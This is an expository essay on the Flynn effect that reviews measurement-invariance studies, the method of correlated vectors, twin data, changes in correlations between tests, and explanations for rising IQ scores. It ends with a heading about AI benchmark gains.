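Some newer data do pass an invariance test, including German data that show a decline in scores. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, studied 19,474 pupils, mostly aged 15, who took part in the PISA school assessments of 2012, 2018 and 2022. The pupils had 14 minutes to answer 16 figural reasoning questions. Each question showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and the pupil had to work out the rule and choose the next two.

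Because an answer is either right or wrong, the model has thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold represents how much of the ability a pupil needs to get a question right. Oberleiter and colleagues first set the thresholds and loadings equal across the three cohorts, which gave a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.968. When they modelled each cohort separately, the CFI ranged from 0.965 to 0.981, so the equality constraints worsened the fit little by this measure. They then also set the residual variances equal, and the CFI fell by 0.004 to 0.964, which is less than the usual limit of a 0.01 drop.

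The chi-square result is less favourable. Chi-square rose by 203 in the last step, which added 32 restrictions, but with almost 20,000 pupils the CFI is probably the better measure of fit.

On the latent scale, figural reasoning fell by 0.34 standard deviations between 2012 and 2022, or about five IQ points. Oberleiter and colleagues consider this a real decline in ability, but a change in the procedure gives some reason to doubt that. Pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, and almost three-quarters of the decline occurred between 2012 and 2018. If working on a screen made all the questions harder in proportion to their loadings, the data would still pass the invariance test. This objection doesn't apply to the decline from 2018 to 2022, because both cohorts used computers, but that decline was only 0.09 standard deviations.

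Austrian studies of the same kind have found gains. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* compares two representative samples, 1,267 people in total, on six measurement-invariant subscales. Scores rose on all six between 2005 and 2024, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, with the largest gains among people with low scores. In *Increasing IQ test scores and decreasing g*, Andrzejewski and colleagues (2024) found gains of 0.21 to 0.91 standard deviations in every domain among 1,392 Austrians between 2005 and 2018.

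These results can be consistent with the Dutch and Norwegian ones because they concern a different level of the test. Wicherts and colleagues tested whether a few broad abilities could explain the gains on many subtests, while the German study tested whether one narrow ability could explain the changes on 16 questions of the same type. The German study's condition is much easier to satisfy. If pupils improved only at figure sequences, all 16 questions could become easier together, and the narrow ability would really have risen. The same improvement would appear as an intercept shift if figure sequences were one subtest in a larger battery.

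The largest of the Austrian gains is almost seven times the smallest. If a rise in general ability (g) alone explained both, one subscale's loading on g would have to be almost seven times the other's, and loadings within an intelligence test rarely differ that much. Each subscale can therefore measure its own ability the same way in 2005 and 2024 even if the battery as a whole does not measure g the same way.

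The loadings on g may have changed too. In the comparison of 2005 and 2024, the share of the differences between people explained by a single factor fell by about four to seven percentage points. Andrzejewski and colleagues found a smaller, statistically insignificant fall, from 90.8 to 89.2 percent. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports no meaningful change among Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers.

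Results were less uniform across a wider range of tests than in these two Austrian studies. Lazaridis (2022), in *Domain-specificity of Flynn effects in the CHC-model*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, analysed 12 tests that a publisher had given to 12,459 Austrian residents between 1996 and 2018. On average, a test's first and last samples were 11 years apart. Lazaridis established invariance where possible and calculated changes both on the latent scale and in raw scores.

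Verbal knowledge and long-term memory improved, and working memory declined. Processing speed and reading changed little. Fluid reasoning, the domain with the largest gains in the twentieth century, had no consistent trend. The working memory result comes from a single task, in which people tap blocks in a given order, and samples only five years apart.

Specialized knowledge, which Lazaridis measured with a test of English for German speakers, was one of the domains that improved. Austrians probably did learn more English between 2009 and 2017. Such a gain can be real and pass every invariance test without anyone taking it for a rise in general intelligence.

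### How much of the gain was real?

Studies of whole test batteries fairly consistently find that measurement invariance does not hold across generations. It failed in all five comparisons by Wicherts and colleagues and in the Norwegian series. The meta-analysis *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* also reports that a lack of invariance substantially affects the trends and limits how they can be interpreted. It is therefore very hard to defend the view that the Flynn effect is simply a rise in the abilities that IQ tests measure.

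Cremieux goes much further, claiming that after correction "the Flynn Effect and its reversal both tend to disappear". This is reasonable for the Norwegian data the post cites in support. But it does not fit the Dutch adults, whose three abilities and g all rose after Wicherts and colleagues had freed the two worst subtests, or the Danish conscripts, whose scores still showed a small gain. It also does not fit the Austrian subscales, on which measurement-invariant scores rose by up to 1.24 standard deviations, or the German decline.

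The size of the real gains is much less certain. The Dutch estimate depends on 77 people, the Danish one covers a single decade in which scores hardly changed, and the Austrian figures describe separate skills. In a partial model, anything that raised scores on the anchor subtests together, including practice at taking tests, counts as a gain in ability. The studies support real gains in several abilities over some periods, in some cases smaller than the rise in scores, but they do not provide a corrected figure to replace the three points a decade.

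## Did general intelligence rise along with the scores?

Several abilities can rise without a rise in the general factor, g. Longer schooling, for example, might improve vocabulary and arithmetic separately without changing g. Psychologists have looked for a rise in g by comparing each subtest's gain with its g loading, by fitting models that contain both g and the individual subtests, and by checking whether the correlations between tests have changed.

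### The method of correlated vectors

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen devised the best-known check, the method of correlated vectors. If g rose, people should have gained most on the subtests that depend most on g. A researcher therefore lists the g loading of each subtest in a battery and the gain on it in standard deviations, then calculates the correlation between the two lists, or vectors.

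The three subtests in the earlier worked example had loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and gained 0.40, 0.30 and 0.90 standard deviations. The average loading is 0.6 and the average gain is 0.53. Subtest A is 0.2 above the average loading but 0.13 below the average gain. Subtest B has exactly the average loading and gained 0.23 less than average, while C is 0.2 below the average loading and 0.37 above the average gain. The correlation is therefore:

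[0.2 × (−0.13) + 0 × (−0.23) + (−0.2) × 0.37] ÷ √[(0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) × (0.13² + 0.23² + 0.37²)] = −0.78

The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton named a positive correlation of this kind the "Jensen effect". *The rule-dependence model explains the commonalities between the Flynn effect and IQ* (Armstrong and Woodley, 2014) reviews findings from the method. Brain size, reaction time and the heritability of subtest scores all show Jensen effects, meaning that their links with test scores are strongest on the subtests with the highest g loadings. Gains from retaking a test and the IQ gains of adopted children show the opposite pattern. Armstrong and Woodley interpret this as a division between biological and cultural influences, and ask which side the Flynn effect falls on.

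Jensen in 1998 and Rushton in 1999 found that generational gains had little relation to g loadings, or a slightly negative one. But in 2001 Roberto Colom and two colleagues reported that scores in Spain had risen most on the subtests with high g loadings. The later Spanish data described above were more mixed. In *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier found small to modest negative correlations between gains and g loadings on two school test batteries with large samples.

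The same two psychologists then pooled every study they could find that covered at least seven subtests. Their meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), includes 11 comparisons from five papers, with 16,663 people (Armstrong and Woodley report over 17,000). After correcting for statistical artifacts, they estimated a correlation of −0.38 between the subtests' g loadings and their score gains.

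If a rise in g were the only cause of the gains, the correlation should be close to +1, so an estimate of −0.38 is strong evidence against that explanation. Armstrong and Woodley go further and cite it as one of two lines of evidence that the Flynn effect "is not occurring on g". They concede that a small part of it may be, because the correlation is only modestly negative. They also suggest that guessing could make the correlation look less negative than it is. Harder questions tend to have higher g loadings, so if later generations guess more often on hard questions, the extra points would look like a gain in g.

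### Why the correlation cannot settle the question

The correlation can be negative even when g has risen a lot. In the worked example, ability rose by half a standard deviation and accounted for more than half of the average gain, but the correlation is −0.78 because subtest C also became much easier. The table's four rows, which all use the same three subtests, show how little can be inferred about ability from the correlation in other cases.

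| What changed between the cohorts | Gain on A | Gain on B | Gain on C | Correlation with loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rose by 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +1.00 |
| Ability rose by 0.5, and every subtest became easier by 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +1.00 |
| Ability rose by 0.5, and C became easier by 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.78 |
| Ability stayed the same, and the subtests became easier by 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.72 |

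Adding a constant to every gain doesn't change a correlation, so the correlation in the second row is as high as in the first. If only ability had changed, A would have gained twice as much as C, because its loading is twice as high. In the second row, A gained 0.90 and C gained 0.70. An invariance test with enough data would reject equal intercepts here, but the method of correlated vectors still gives a correlation of 1.

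Wicherts and colleagues applied Jensen's method of correlated vectors to Dutch data in which measurement invariance fails, and obtained correlations of +0.60 and +0.58. A researcher who relied on those correlations alone would have concluded that the Dutch gains were mainly gains in g, but the intercepts show that the measured abilities cannot explain all of the gains. Dolan and colleagues had found the same weakness in the studies of ethnic groups described earlier, which also used Jensen's method.

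The Dutch figures also have the opposite sign to those of te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, who studied the same country with different tests. Part of the reason may be that the method uses very little data. A battery of 11 subtests supplies only 11 pairs of numbers, however many people take it, so a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.88. Pooling studies can make the estimate more precise, but it cannot solve the problem shown in the table, because even precise correlations would leave open whether ability rose.

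The loadings also depend on which tests are in the battery. Raven's matrices, on which scores have risen by five to seven points a decade, usually have a very high g loading, and this has been an argument that g has risen. Armstrong and Woodley point to a 2004 study with an unusually wide range of tests, in which Raven's had a loading of only 0.67, compared with 0.81 or 0.82 for three vocabulary tests. The researchers used a modified version of Raven's, so the exact figure is uncertain. But moving one subtest with a very large gain from the top of the list of loadings to the middle can easily change the sign of the correlation between gains and loadings.

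### Louisville twins, 1957 to 1999

A better approach is to put g and the subtests in one model and estimate how far each subtest departs from its expected gain. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande and colleagues, August 2026) did this with data on 1,187 twins from the Louisville, Kentucky, area who took the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. Most of the twins took it several times between the ages of 7 and 15, and the study ran long enough to use three successive editions.

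Their model is of the MIMIC type used for the Norwegian conscripts, with the child's date of birth in place of the year of testing and the edition of the test as a second influence:

subtest score = loading × g + direct effect of birth date + direct effect of edition + residual

If gains were proportional to g loadings, both direct effects would be zero. A positive direct effect of birth date means that later-born children gained more on the subtest than its g loading predicts. A negative direct effect of the edition also means a larger gain than predicted. Newer norms lower scores, so if scores on a subtest fall unusually far under a new edition, the population's performance on it must have risen unusually fast.

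Giangrande and colleagues began with a version that had no direct effects, and estimated that g rose by 3.1 IQ points a decade. They then added direct effects for one subtest at a time. Eight of the 11 subtests had gained either more or less than their loadings predicted, judging by birth date, edition or both. The table gives the results for birth date that differed significantly from zero.

| Subtest | Task | Gain above or below prediction (IQ points a decade) |
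|---|---|---|
| Coding | Copying symbols at speed | +3.25 |
| Picture Arrangement | Putting pictures in order to tell a story | +3.20 |
| Picture Completion | Spotting what is missing from a picture | +1.15 |
| Block Design | Copying patterns with blocks | +1.05 |
| Similarities | Explaining what two things have in common | −1.10 |
| Information | General knowledge | −1.90 |
| Vocabulary | Defining words | −3.25 |

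The Block Design result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests the researchers ran. The eighth subtest, Digit Span, differed from its prediction only when judged by edition. Comprehension, Arithmetic and Object Assembly gained about as much as their loadings predicted.

Giangrande and colleagues call the departures from prediction small to moderate. But on Coding and Vocabulary they are slightly larger than the estimated gain in g, so a researcher who knew only that g had risen by 3.1 points would predict the gains on these subtests very badly. Nonverbal subtests generally gained more than predicted and verbal ones less, yet verbal IQ rose about as fast with birth date as nonverbal IQ (3.1 and 2.9 points a decade). These two results are compatible if the verbal subtests have higher g loadings, because the model then predicts larger gains on them.

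For five subtests, birth date and edition both gave significant results, and the two agreed each time. This agreement is weaker evidence than a replication would be, because later-born children also took newer editions and the model has to separate two influences that largely changed together. If the model overestimates the gain due to birth date, it will tend to make the opposite error for edition, and in this analysis opposite errors look like agreement.

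### How far to trust the 3.1 points

The model fits the data poorly. Its comparative fit index is about 0.62 (researchers usually want at least 0.95), and its standardized root mean square residual is about 0.12 (they usually want less than 0.08). A third measure, the RMSEA, is 0.065, only slightly above its usual limit. Giangrande and colleagues attribute the misfit partly to using a single factor, since the Wechsler test also measures narrower abilities such as verbal comprehension. They chose one factor to match earlier research on g, and caution that the usual limits may be unsuitable for such a complex model.

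Some of the estimates are hard to reconcile. When the researchers modelled each subtest separately, Picture Completion scores did not rise with birth date (the estimate was a fall of 0.75 points a decade, well within sampling error). In the model with g, the same subtest gained 1.15 points a decade more than a rising g would predict. Similarities gained less than a rising g would predict, although it had by far the largest gain in Flynn's American data and one of the two worst-fitting intercepts in the Dutch data. The finding that gains were uneven is therefore more secure than the figure for any particular subtest.

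The 3.1-point estimate needs the most caution. The model version that produced it has no direct effects, so it can represent a general rise in scores only as a rise in g. The later versions free one subtest and use the other ten as anchors, assuming that they gained exactly in proportion to their g loadings. The study's own results suggest that most of the ten are unsuitable for this. Giangrande and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed measurement invariance without testing it. Their study is good evidence that the gains were not proportional to g loadings, but it does not establish that g rose by three points a decade.

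### Are the correlations between tests weakening?

Other studies look for changes in the positive manifold. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues argue that people have become more specialized, and they use the decathlon as an analogy. Athletes who are good at one event tend to be good at the others, so the events share a general factor. An athlete who trains only for the high jump will at first collect more points overall, but the high jump result will be a poorer guide to how well that athlete runs or throws. If each generation specializes more than the last, average test scores could rise while the correlations between tests weaken.

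Specialization weakens correlations only if people specialize in different things. If the whole population practised the high jump and everyone improved by ten centimetres, the correlations would not change. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a society in which individuals develop different strengths and one that puts more weight on some abilities for everybody.

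The evidence that correlations have weakened is mixed. *Increasing IQ test scores and decreasing g* found a small fall in R², its measure of the positive manifold, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the researchers call their evidence tentative despite the title. The share of participants whose highest qualification was university entrance also rose from 24 to 41 percent between the first sample, in about 2005, and the last, in 2018, which could have affected both the scores and the correlations.

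The researchers also measured specialization by the gap between each person's numerical and verbal scores. The average gap grew from 0.60 to 0.67 standard deviations. Because they standardized the scores within each cohort, a larger average gap mostly reflects a lower correlation between the two scores, so it isn't separate evidence. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these gaps correspond to a fall in the correlation from about 0.72 to 0.65.

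*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* describes the larger fall between the 2005 and 2024 Austrian samples as statistically significant, although its own data showed no such change. Older studies reported weaker correlations among French children and Italian pupils.

The largest study points slightly the other way. Andrzejewski and colleagues used a survey of 128,610 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries, tested between 2005 and 2022. The tests included naming as many animals as possible in a minute and recalling a list of ten words. Scores rose by 0.48 standard deviations on naming animals, 0.38 on immediate recall, 0.27 on delayed recall, and about 0.1 on two sets of arithmetic questions. Over the same period, R² increased from 0.841 to 0.850, a very small change, though statistically significant in a sample this large. It rose significantly in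 Hungary and Israel, fell significantly in Greece and Latvia, and did not change significantly in the other countries with enough data.

R² probably measures how accurately the tests together can estimate a single factor, although the Viennese researchers describe it as the variance that the factor explains. It cannot be the share of all the differences in test scores, because correlations among the four tests available since 2005 average 0.48 in the European survey, and with correlations of that size no single factor could explain much more than 60 percent of the differences. The same correlations give a value of about 0.85 for the accuracy of the estimate. That accuracy depends mostly on the tests with the highest loadings, which in this survey are the two recall tests. Both use the same ten words, so a small increase in R² could mean only that immediate and delayed recall had become more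 closely related.

Other measures do not always show the same trend as R². In Austria, R² rose slightly between 2005 and 2022, but hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the reliable variation in scores comes from a general factor, fell from 0.71 in 2011 to 0.50 in 2022. Because the results depend so much on the country, the tests and the measure, a general weakening of the positive manifold is possible but not established.

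### Correlations and average levels

Even a well-established change in the correlations would be weak evidence about whether average g rose. If everyone improves by the same amount, whether in g or in a single skill such as the high jump, every correlation stays the same.

Correlations would therefore stay stable if g rose by a full standard deviation for everybody, if each subtest became easier by some amount unrelated to g, or if nothing changed. *To g or Not to g?* makes the same criticism of earlier studies for treating stable correlations alongside rising scores as a sign that g had risen, and weakening correlations as a sign that subtest scores had risen independently of g.

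Correlations can also weaken without any change in how the tests depend on g. Suppose two subtests have g loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, so that they correlate at 0.56. If people become more alike in g, so that its variance falls by a quarter, and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.49. This may have happened in Austria, where low scorers gained the most between 2005 and 2024. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* itself suggests that a narrower spread of ability could have contributed to the decline in correlations. Average g could then have risen considerably, because a rise concentrated among people with low g would raise the average and reduce the spread.

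These studies do bear on a different question, how well a person's score on one test predicts their score on another. If the positive correlations between tests (the positive manifold) weaken, an IQ score will summarize a person's abilities less well, whatever has happened to the average score.

### The case for some gain in g

Several results favour a real gain in g. In the second-order model of the Dutch WAIS, g rose even after Wicherts and colleagues freed the two worst-fitting subtests. Scores have also often risen across a whole battery, as they did on all six Austrian subscales. Separate improvements in each skill could produce this pattern, but so could a modest rise in g combined with larger gains in specific skills. The evidence from correlated vectors and the positive manifold does not rule out the second explanation.

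The main evidence against a rise in general intelligence (g) comes from very simple tasks. Armstrong and Woodley report no improvement in reaction time or in inspection time, the shortest time people can see a figure and still judge it correctly. Some psychologists, including Jensen, regarded such tasks as unusually pure measures of the mental speed on which they thought g depends. If they were right, the lack of improvement is a serious problem for the view that g rose. But if g reflects reasoning or working memory more than speed, there is little reason to expect a rise in g to make reactions faster.

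Researchers also disagree about whether g is the kind of thing that can rise. The formulas above treat it as one ability that contributes to every test. *To g or Not to g?* points to a rival theory, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other develop during childhood. Tests would then correlate positively even without a single ability behind them all. On that theory, a rise in average g could only mean that many abilities had risen, and whether g had risen would depend on how each ability was weighted.

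If g is a single ability, the subtests that gained least give a rough idea of how far it could have risen. Vocabulary rose by about three points in Flynn's 55 years of American data. If Vocabulary has a g loading of 0.8 and did not become harder for people of the same ability, g rose by about four points (3 ÷ 0.8), while Full Scale IQ rose by about 18. The true rise in g could be higher if old-fashioned words held Vocabulary scores down, or lower if longer schooling raised them. A four-point gain would be real but far too small to explain the Flynn effect.

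The claim that the Flynn effect is "not on g" is therefore too strong, because it relies mainly on a method that can give a negative result when g has risen and a positive one when it has not. Failed invariance tests, the Louisville twins and the very uneven gains on individual subtests all support a more limited claim, that the gains were not only gains in g and were not proportional to g loadings. This claim holds whether g rose a little or not at all.

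## If it was not only general intelligence, what rose, and did it matter outside the test?

Scores have risen especially fast on Similarities and Raven's matrices, which both require people to look past particular objects to an abstract category or rule. Psychologists disagree about whether people came to think differently, became familiar with this kind of puzzle, or only changed how they take tests.

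### Scientific habits of thought

Flynn illustrates the change with a question about how dogs and rabbits are alike. He suggests a boy in 1900 would have answered that people hunt rabbits with dogs, while a boy in 2007 would answer that both are mammals. On Similarities, the first answer scores zero and the second gets full marks. Flynn thinks the spread of science through schooling and modern work led people to classify things by scientific category instead of by use, and to apply logic to hypothetical cases and abstract patterns, which helps on Raven's. Vocabulary and Information draw on everyday words and facts, so these habits would help little on those subtests.

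Flynn supports this with interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria held with peasants in the early Soviet Union. Luria told them that bears are always white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole. When he asked what colour the bears there were, they replied that they had only seen brown bears. In Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, Flynn says they didn't consider hypothetical questions meaningful.

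Schooling changed enough to have had a large effect. At the start of the twentieth century most Americans spent no more than seven years in school, whereas about half of adults now have some higher education. Flynn and William Dickens argue that a "social multiplier" amplifies such changes. When most people finish high school, anyone who wants to stand out needs a degree, and parents and employers come to expect more. People respond by improving, which raises the average they are trying to match. A modest initial change could therefore produce a large rise in scores within a generation.

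Flynn's account fits the subtests well, but he developed it after seeing which ones had risen, so the fit is weak evidence. The dogs and rabbits example is also ambiguous. Flynn writes that the boy of 1900 would have found it too trivial to mention that both are mammals. If the boy knew this but thought the examiner wanted something useful, later children scored higher because they better understood what examiners want. They may not have reasoned any better.

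### Which puzzles became easier

Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, turned a similar idea into a prediction about individual questions. They started from the fact that an analogy is easy when the things that correspond look alike. In "AB is to CE as AB is to C_", for example, the missing letter is obviously E. It is harder to complete "PQR is to RPQ as TPT is to QQ_". The answer is P, because every letter must appear twice in each half of the analogy. Nothing about the letter P itself suggests that it belongs to a pair, so people have to work out that role for themselves. (Fox and Mitchum's own versions use symbols as well as letters.)

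They proposed that later generations were better at matching things that look different but have the same role. To test this, they graded the rules in all 36 questions of an advanced version of Raven's. At the lowest level, corresponding parts look alike and appear in the same position. At the middle level, they share only their appearance or their position, and at the highest level they share neither. If they were right, later generations would have gained most on questions with high-level rules and shown no special gain on questions that are hard only because they combine several rules.

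Fox and Mitchum then compared the share of people who answered each question correctly in two groups. The first was 2,256 young people in Britain, born around 1940 and tested around 1961, and the second was 1,611 students from four countries, born around 1990. The groups got almost the same share right overall (60% and 63%) because the earlier group, made up of air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers, scored well for its time. The comparison therefore can't show how much scores rose, but it can show which questions had become relatively easier.

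As Fox and Mitchum expected, the later group's advantage tended to be larger on higher-level questions. The correlation between a question's level and the change in its pass rate was 0.60 after they allowed for the number of rules. Questions with more rules were harder for both groups, but the corresponding correlation for the number of rules was −0.10, so the later group was not simply better at hard questions. All five samples in the later group showed the same pattern, but each was compared with the same British sample, so anything unusual about the young people in that sample would affect all five results.

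In a second study, Fox and Mitchum analyzed wrong answers as well as right ones, because some wrong options satisfy one of a question's rules but not the others. They compared 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19. Older people had worked out more rules than younger people with the same total score. Fox and Mitchum infer that the older group lost points mainly because they had trouble matching unlike parts. But their direct measure of that ability did not show the expected difference, possibly because too few wrong options could reveal it. Age could also explain some of the results.

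The replication, *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014), removed the problem of age by using data on two groups who were all between 58 and 79 when tested. The data came from Long Beach, California, and covered 511 people born between 1899 and 1920 and 723 born between 1921 and 1940. The tests asked them to continue a series of letters, or of months and days. In the series *aybycydy_*, the repeated *y* separates the steps, and people need only know the alphabet to see that *e* comes next. The series *abbacddceff_* also continues with *e*, but to see this people must notice that *a*, *c* and *e* have the same role, each opening and closing a group of four.

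The later cohort scored 0.38 standard deviations higher, or about six IQ points. Its members also did better on the more abstract questions than members of the earlier cohort with the same overall ability on the tests. This is better evidence than Flynn's examples, because Fox and Mitchum had developed the theory on a different kind of puzzle. But the more abstract series may be harder to keep in mind, so better working memory could explain part of the result.

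### Learning the rules of the puzzles

People usually do better when they retake a test, and Armstrong and Woodley argue that the Flynn effect works in much the same way. Scores on Raven's are especially sensitive to both retaking and the Flynn effect. According to one analysis they cite, combinations of just five rules can solve all of the test's questions. Experiments have found that people keep trying rules they have already used, and that they find the rules faster after practice.

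Armstrong and Woodley's rule-dependence model is that schooling may have given whole populations something like a practice session, by teaching rules of thumb and, in some cases, how to solve the test questions themselves. Puzzle books and games may have helped too. Armstrong and Woodley distinguish this exposure to particular rules, which would help only with puzzles that use those rules, from a greater sensitivity to rules in general, which would also help people find new ones. They think both contributed, but their data cannot separate the two.

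To test the model, they sorted 14 tests into four levels by how much people can rely on a small set of reusable rules. Drawing a person is at the lowest level and Raven's is at the highest. The model predicts larger gains at higher levels, and the correlation between a test's level and its gain per decade was 0.60.

The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Armstrong and Woodley assigned the levels themselves and concede that this was subjective. Two of the 14 tests are versions of Raven's, on which they base much of their argument. Without those two, the correlation calculated from their figures is only about 0.26. There are also clear exceptions. Scores on the Cattell Culture Fair test, which is at the second-highest level, rose by 1.3 points a decade, while scores on Coding, at the lowest level, rose by 3.2.

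### Guessing, nutrition and other causes

In 1996 the psychologist Chris Brand proposed that later generations were more willing to guess. On a multiple-choice test with eight options, someone who guesses at 16 questions instead of leaving them blank will get two more right on average. Armstrong and Woodley cite later research suggesting that guessing accounts for part of the Flynn effect. Guessing can't account for all of it, since children taking Similarities have no options to choose from and must explain their answers.

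Better nutrition and health could have raised scores by improving brain development. Food supplements raise scores in some studies, but Fox and Mitchum note that the effects are fairly small and that improvements in nutrition don't match the gains well in time or place. They also consider a genetic explanation, but a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers counts against it, because the Flynn effect appeared even between brothers, which genetic change cannot explain.

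If nutrition or basic schooling were the main cause, people with low scores should have gained the most. Some studies have found this pattern, but a 2011 analysis of 1.7 million test results from American pupils found that the top 5% were gaining at the usual rate. The psychologist Joseph Rodgers told Scientific American that there must be four or five main causes, with nutrition, universal education and smaller families among the most likely.

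*To g or Not to g?* favours the idea that people have become more specialized. This could explain why the gains were uneven, but it is less clear why they would be so large on abstract puzzles in particular.

### Are the gains "hollow"?

Some psychologists call gains that are not on g "hollow", meaning that people improved at certain tests without becoming more intelligent. Their case depends on Jensen's argument that tests predict success at school and work only because they measure g. If so, a gain that leaves g unchanged should bring no benefit outside the test, just as someone who practises matrix puzzles for a week will score higher but won't do their job any better.

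Armstrong and Woodley reject that premise, even though they believe the gains are largely not on g. They cite a 2008 study in which American college entrance tests still predicted students' grades after the researchers removed the influence of g. This shows that other abilities can matter. But the study compared students of the same generation, so it doesn't show that the skills that rose between generations are useful.

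Giangrande and colleagues make two replies in *To g or Not to g?* First, they argue that g is a statistical summary of test scores, not intelligence itself. They consider theories without a single general ability, such as mutualism, equally plausible, and these theories allow abilities to rise by different amounts. Second, following Flynn and his colleagues, they point out that iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome and brain injury lower some scores more than others, in a pattern that doesn't exactly follow g loadings. Because nobody would call this harm hollow, they see no reason to dismiss gains with a similar pattern.

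The comparison with brain injury is a good argument that a change can be important without following g loadings, but it does not establish that the Flynn effect is important. We know that brain injuries are harmful because injured people have trouble with everyday life, whatever the pattern of their test scores. To show that the gains were beneficial, psychologists need similar evidence from outside IQ tests.

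### The search for signs outside the tests

Flynn looked for effects outside IQ tests in American school results. Between 1971 and 2002, reading scores in fourth and eighth grade rose by the equivalent of almost four IQ points, but by twelfth grade the gain had almost disappeared. Between 1973 and 2000, mathematics scores rose by almost seven points in the lower grades and not at all in twelfth grade. Flynn suggests that children were learning to calculate earlier but had not become better at mathematical reasoning, which they need for more advanced work.

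He also cites the Vineland scale, which measures how well people cope with everyday life. Children scored no higher on communication or social skills than a sample tested in 1984. They scored lower on daily living skills, though that part of the scale included outdated tasks such as hemming clothes. If general ability had risen as much as IQ scores, twelfth-grade results or Vineland scores should have improved somewhat.

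The psychologist Robert Howard was more optimistic. In *Preliminary real-world evidence that average human intelligence really is rising* (1999), he used chess as a test because its rules stay the same and players have objective ratings. The median age of the world's ten best players fell from the late thirties in the 1970s to the mid-twenties in the 1990s. Howard attributed this to rising intelligence, which would give each new generation an advantage over its elders.

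Gobet, Campitelli and Waters (2002), in *Rise of human intelligence*, consider changes in the chess world a better explanation. Young players were starting earlier, often with top coaches, and had computer databases of past games to study. The number of tournaments recorded per decade grew 53-fold over the century, which gave young players far more practice, and larger prizes let more of them play professionally. Shorter time limits and fewer rest days also favoured younger players.

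The number of players matters too, because the more people play, the more exceptional the best are likely to be, even if average talent stays the same. The international federation listed about 600 players above a certain rating in 1971 and about 18,000 in 2001. Gobet and colleagues also point out that nobody has clearly established a link between intelligence and chess skill in adults. *How intellectual is chess?* (2006), a reply to a later paper by Howard, likewise denies that top players need a high IQ.

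ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* reports that computer analyses of games suggest today's top chess players are stronger than those of the 1970s, perhaps partly because of computers. Chess may therefore be a skill that rose considerably without any rise in general intelligence.

Howard (2001), in *Searching the real world for signs of rising population intelligence*, added other indicators, and discussed many of their weaknesses himself.

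| Indicator | What Howard found | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and go | Winners of major titles became younger for a time, then older again | There were few winners to study, and established go professionals control who can join them |
| Intellectual disability | The share of American pupils with this diagnosis fell from 2.2% in 1976–77 to 1.3% in 1997–98 | Schools may have diagnosed more of these pupils as learning disabled instead |
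| Scientific output | The number of published articles rose greatly between 1955 and 1997 | There were also many more scientists, and articles per author fell from 0.97 to 0.77 |
| Views of experienced teachers in and around Sydney | Most saw no rise in pupils' general intelligence or literacy since 1979, but thought practical ability had risen | Most also thought motivation had fallen, which could hide a gain in ability |

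Howard argues that no single indicator is decisive but that together they suggest a real rise in intelligence. The combined evidence is weaker than it may seem, because most of the indicators could have changed for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and the teachers' views mostly count against a rise.

Howard also mentions a study more relevant to Flynn's account, which found that congressional speeches, newspaper editorials and similar texts were more complex in 1970–1993 than in 1916–1932. We would expect this if people had become more used to abstract reasoning, but the texts came from a small elite, and longer education could have changed how its members wrote without changing how they reasoned. Armstrong and Woodley point to economic growth, which followed a similar course to the Flynn effect. But many things grew over the twentieth century, and wealth could have raised test scores instead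 of the other way round.

### An artifact, a narrow skill or a general ability

A rise in scores can come from an artifact of testing, an improvement in a real but narrow skill, or an improvement in general ability. These differ in how far the improvement extends beyond the test. People often ask only whether the gains were "real", which doesn't distinguish a narrow skill from a general ability.

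| What rose | Example | How far the gain extends |
|---|---|---|
| An artifact of testing | People guess more often on multiple-choice questions | It disappears when the same questions have no answer options |
| A narrow skill | People get better at seeing what unlike things have in common | It helps with other tasks that need this skill, but not with unrelated ones such as spelling |
| A general ability | People get better at reasoning and learning of all kinds | It helps with most mental tasks, including ones very unlike the test |

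Measurement invariance tests can't tell an artifact from a narrow skill, so researchers have to check whether the later cohort also does better on different tasks that need the same skill. Fox and Mitchum's work comes closest to this. They found signs of more abstract reasoning on matrices and on both kinds of series, which favours a real skill over familiarity with one test. But these are all puzzles from intelligence tests, so it is still uncertain how much the skill helps in everyday life.

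The evidence for a large rise in general ability is weaker. American children's Arithmetic scores rose very little, and twelfth-grade results barely moved. The Flynn effect may well combine some points from guessing, more from abstract reasoning, and a small rise in general ability.

A narrow skill can still be very valuable. Most people would consider a large rise in literacy a major achievement even if it left every other ability unchanged.

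## What would have to be true for an AI benchmark gain to be a gain in general capability?

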